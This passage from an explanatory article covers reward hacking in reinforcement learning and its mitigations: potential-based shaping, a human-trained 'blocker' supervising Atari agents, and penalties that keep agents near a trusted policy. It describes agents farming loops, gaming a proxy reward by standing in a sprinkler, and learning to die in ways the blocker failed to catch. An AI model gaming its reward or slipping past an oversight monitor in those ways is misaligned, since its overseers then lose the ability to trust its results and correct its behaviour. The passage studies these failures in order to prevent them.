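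The formula includes the factor γ because discounting makes a later loss count for less than an equal earlier gain. Suppose an agent moves back and forth between two states with potentials 0 and 1, and γ is 0.99. If it received the plain differences in potential, it would gain 1 on the way out and lose a discounted 0.99 on the way back, for a net gain of 0.01 per round trip. With the factor, it receives 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99 on the way out and 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1 on the way back. The −1 is discounted to −0.99, so the net gain is zero.

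The same cancellation gives the general result. Over an endless run that starts in s₀, with potentials that stay within fixed bounds, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

This total depends only on where the agent starts, so the shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. This also holds for games that end, as long as the potential is zero after the end.

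*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A designer who knows the environment well may still be able to use another kind of change, but has to check it for loops that let the agent collect reward endlessly.

The result also implies that shaping can't fix an original reward that makes looping the best policy. In the coin game at γ = 0.999, a potential of 10 in the starting state lowers the value of staying from 99.5 to 89.5 and of leaving from 95.1 to 85.1, so staying is still better. In CoastRunners, the points for targets were the original reward. If OpenAI was right that circling earned the most points, a potential based on progress along the course might have helped the agent learn to race, but it would not have made racing the better policy.

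Shaping can help an agent that farms only because it has never found anything better. At γ = 0.99, the agent in the coin game should leave, but it has to walk 50 steps before it can learn this. If the potential of each square is its distance from the coin, the agent no longer has to find the door by luck, because every step towards the door except the last immediately earns between 0.51 and 0.99 points. The coin pays 1 point every ten steps, an average of only 0.1 per step.

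The designer needs a good potential for this to work. Klassen notes that learning would be easy if each state's potential equalled the most reward an agent could collect from there, but a designer who knew those values would have little need to train an agent. In a grid where moves succeed 80 percent of the time and otherwise go in a random direction, dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 gives a usable estimate of the number of moves needed to reach it. In NetHack, estimating how far a character is from winning is much harder.

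Reward clipping can also undo the guarantee. Suppose the potential is the height of a player on a ladder, with no discounting. The player climbs ten rungs, earning 1 point for each, then jumps off and should lose 10 points at once. If the software clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the player loses only 1 point for the fall and gains 9 points overall each time it climbs and jumps. A designer who uses shaping with Atari agents can prevent this by not clipping the extra reward, or by keeping every change in potential small.

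### Putting a person in the way

A person watching an agent could stop it from taking the action that keeps a loop going. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this in three Atari games, including one where agents learn to die on purpose.

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird chased by a coyote and earns points by eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. Level 2 takes an agent a long time to master, so for a while it can earn more on level 1. If it dies at the right moment, it has to repeat part of level 1 and collects those points again. Saunders and colleagues call this a local optimum in which a human player would never get stuck. The agent's number of lives presumably limits how often it can do this in one game.

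The researchers decided that losing a life on level 1 should count as a catastrophe, meaning something the agent must never do, even while learning. Their method has three stages:

1. A person watches the agent play a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent chooses an action that would lead to a catastrophe, the person replaces it with a safe one and the agent receives a penalty.
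2. The researchers train a neural network, the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. They set it to block too much rather than too little, as long as the agent can still learn the game.
3. The blocker replaces the person and supervises the agent for another 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed.

In Road Runner, the final blocker reduced deaths from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000, but the aim was zero. Catastrophes did fall to zero in the other two games, where the researchers had chosen simpler ones to prevent, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong.

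With an earlier blocker for Road Runner, the agent rarely died at first, but after 16 million frames it died almost as often as an agent with no supervision. It had found a way to die that looked unlike the examples in the blocker's training data, so the blocker did not prevent it. Saunders and colleagues compare the agent's exploration to a random search for the blocker's mistakes, since any death the blocker misses earns extra points and training then makes it more frequent.

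The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames used to train the blocker, and retraining it on the corrected frames cut the death rate by a factor of 20. It is encouraging that such a small correction helped so much, but they only noticed the failure because they were still counting deaths long after the person had stopped watching.

A penalty without a blocker did not work as well. Saunders and colleagues tested agents that lost many points for causing a catastrophe but were free to cause one. In Road Runner, the penalty was 15,000 points more than the agents' best total reward, so no points gained by dying could make up for it, but the agents kept dying. In Pong, the researchers traced the continuing catastrophes to forgetting. An agent that has avoided the forbidden area for a long time gets no new experience of the penalty, and its network gradually loses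 what it had learned. Even after the Pong agent had mastered the game, its chance of choosing a forbidden action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. If training continues, an agent can therefore return to a loop it had learned to avoid.

The main cost is the person's time, for which Saunders and colleagues give a formula:

time = seconds per decision × decisions per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

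In Pong, each decision took 0.8 seconds, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 decisions, and the blocker needed 120 examples of these attempts. Collecting them took 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 16,000 seconds, or a little over four hours. With a more careful agent that attempted a catastrophe only once in 100,000 decisions, it would have taken about 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent may need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from, the estimate is at least a year.

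The method suits Road Runner because a person can recognise the unwanted event just before it happens. Farming usually has no such moment, because each turn of the boat in the lagoon is ordinary steering and only the repetition is a problem. A person could instead declare the lagoon out of bounds, much as Saunders and colleagues did with part of the screen in Pong, but they would first have to know that the agent might farm there.

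### Keeping the agent close to a trusted policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a method that doesn't require designers to know about the loop in advance. They start with a trusted policy that behaves acceptably, such as one that imitates ordinary human players. They then train the agent on the proxy reward but subtract a penalty if it spends its time in situations very different from those the trusted policy encounters.

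To measure this difference, let μ(s, a) be the share of its time that the agent spends in state s taking action a, with later steps discounted as usual. Let μ₀(s, a) be the same share for the trusted policy. The chi-squared divergence between them is

χ² = Σ μ(s, a) × [μ(s, a)/μ₀(s, a) − 1]

Suppose the trusted boat spends 1 percent of its time in the lagoon and 99 percent elsewhere. If we ignore everything else about the boats, an agent that spends 2 percent of its time there has a χ² divergence of about 0.01. An agent that spends 97 percent there has a χ² divergence of about 93. If the agent goes somewhere the trusted boat never goes, the divergence is infinite.

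The agent then maximises

J(proxy) − σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²

where J(proxy) is its value under the proxy reward and σ measures how much the proxy varies while the trusted policy plays. The correlation r measures how closely the proxy follows the true reward in the same play. If the proxy follows it perfectly, r is 1 and the penalty disappears. A weaker correlation makes the penalty larger.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the agent does better than the trusted policy on the true reward if its proxy value has risen by more than σ√(1 − r²) × √χ². With r = 0.6, the required gain is only 0.08σ for the boat that spends 2 percent of its time in the lagoon, but 7.7σ for the boat that spends 97 percent there. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any policy meets this condition, so the agent may have no provably safe way to improve.

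People who train language models already use a related penalty, which compares the agent's actions with the trusted policy's rather than comparing where each spends its time. In a game, this penalty can miss the problem, because a boat that steers slightly further left than the trusted boat at each moment takes nearly the same actions but can end up in the lagoon. Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar case in the blood sugar task, where slightly smaller doses of insulin left the simulated patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

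They tested both kinds of penalty in five settings. Three were the traffic, epidemic and blood sugar tasks that Pan and colleagues had used, and one involved text generation. The fifth is the closest to farming. A robot has to water tomatoes on a grid, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. These are the median true rewards over five training runs, and higher is better:

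| Setting | Trusted policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on where time is spent | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

With a penalty on where it spent its time, the agent did better than the trusted policy in every setting, whereas without a penalty it always did worse. In the tomato garden, the penalized agent also beat an agent trained on the true reward, presumably because that agent hadn't found the best policy.

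A penalty for unfamiliar situations discourages an agent from finding a much better policy as well as from finding a loop. This is clearest in the epidemic task, where training on the true reward improved on the trusted policy by 9.61, while the penalised agent improved on it by only 1.09, or 11 percent as much. In the traffic and blood sugar tasks, the penalised agent achieved about 85 percent of the possible improvement.

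The results in the table also depend on knowing the true reward, which designers normally don't know. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths for each penalty and reported the one with the highest true reward. They found that the penalty on where time is spent worked well over a fairly wide range of strengths, so the choice may not need to be exact.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tried to make the method more cautious. They consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy while the trusted policy plays, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If m is the agent's gain in proxy value over the trusted policy, measured in units of σ, the agent maximises

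r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²)

This is positive when m is greater than √(1 − r²) × √χ², the same condition as in Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem. The new formula therefore guarantees an improvement for the same policies as the old one, but it changes how training ranks the policies, and so which one the agent ends up with.

Liu and colleagues also found that agents trained with the earlier method still visited some situations that the trusted policy never reached, although the penalty there should have been infinite. The software can't calculate χ² exactly, so it trains a second network to tell the two policies' experiences apart and estimates the penalty from that network's output. In the earlier experiments, this network had too little training to recognise some unfamiliar situations. Training it more reduced the time agents spent in those situations, even with the original formula.

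In the traffic, epidemic, blood sugar and text settings, the new agents scored better on average than the earlier ones under the worst-case reward, and remained competitive on the true reward. But Liu and colleagues excluded runs that entered situations unknown to the trusted policy from the worst-case averages, and reported the time spent in those situations separately. A new loop would be most likely to appear in the excluded runs. In the epidemic and blood sugar tasks, the second network flagged no such situations, which Liu and colleagues say could mean that it failed to detect them.

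Designers still have to choose r without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues trained agents with several values of r and kept the value with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood sugar. They say nobody has a principled way to find the right value. Setting r too high makes the penalty too weak, and setting it too low keeps the agent closer to the trusted policy than necessary.

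Both methods also depend on how the trusted policy plays. An agent can lurk at the edge of the screen in Asteroids without penalty if the trusted policy imitates players who do the same. If the policy imitates beginners who rarely finish the first level, the agent receives a heavy penalty for reaching the second.
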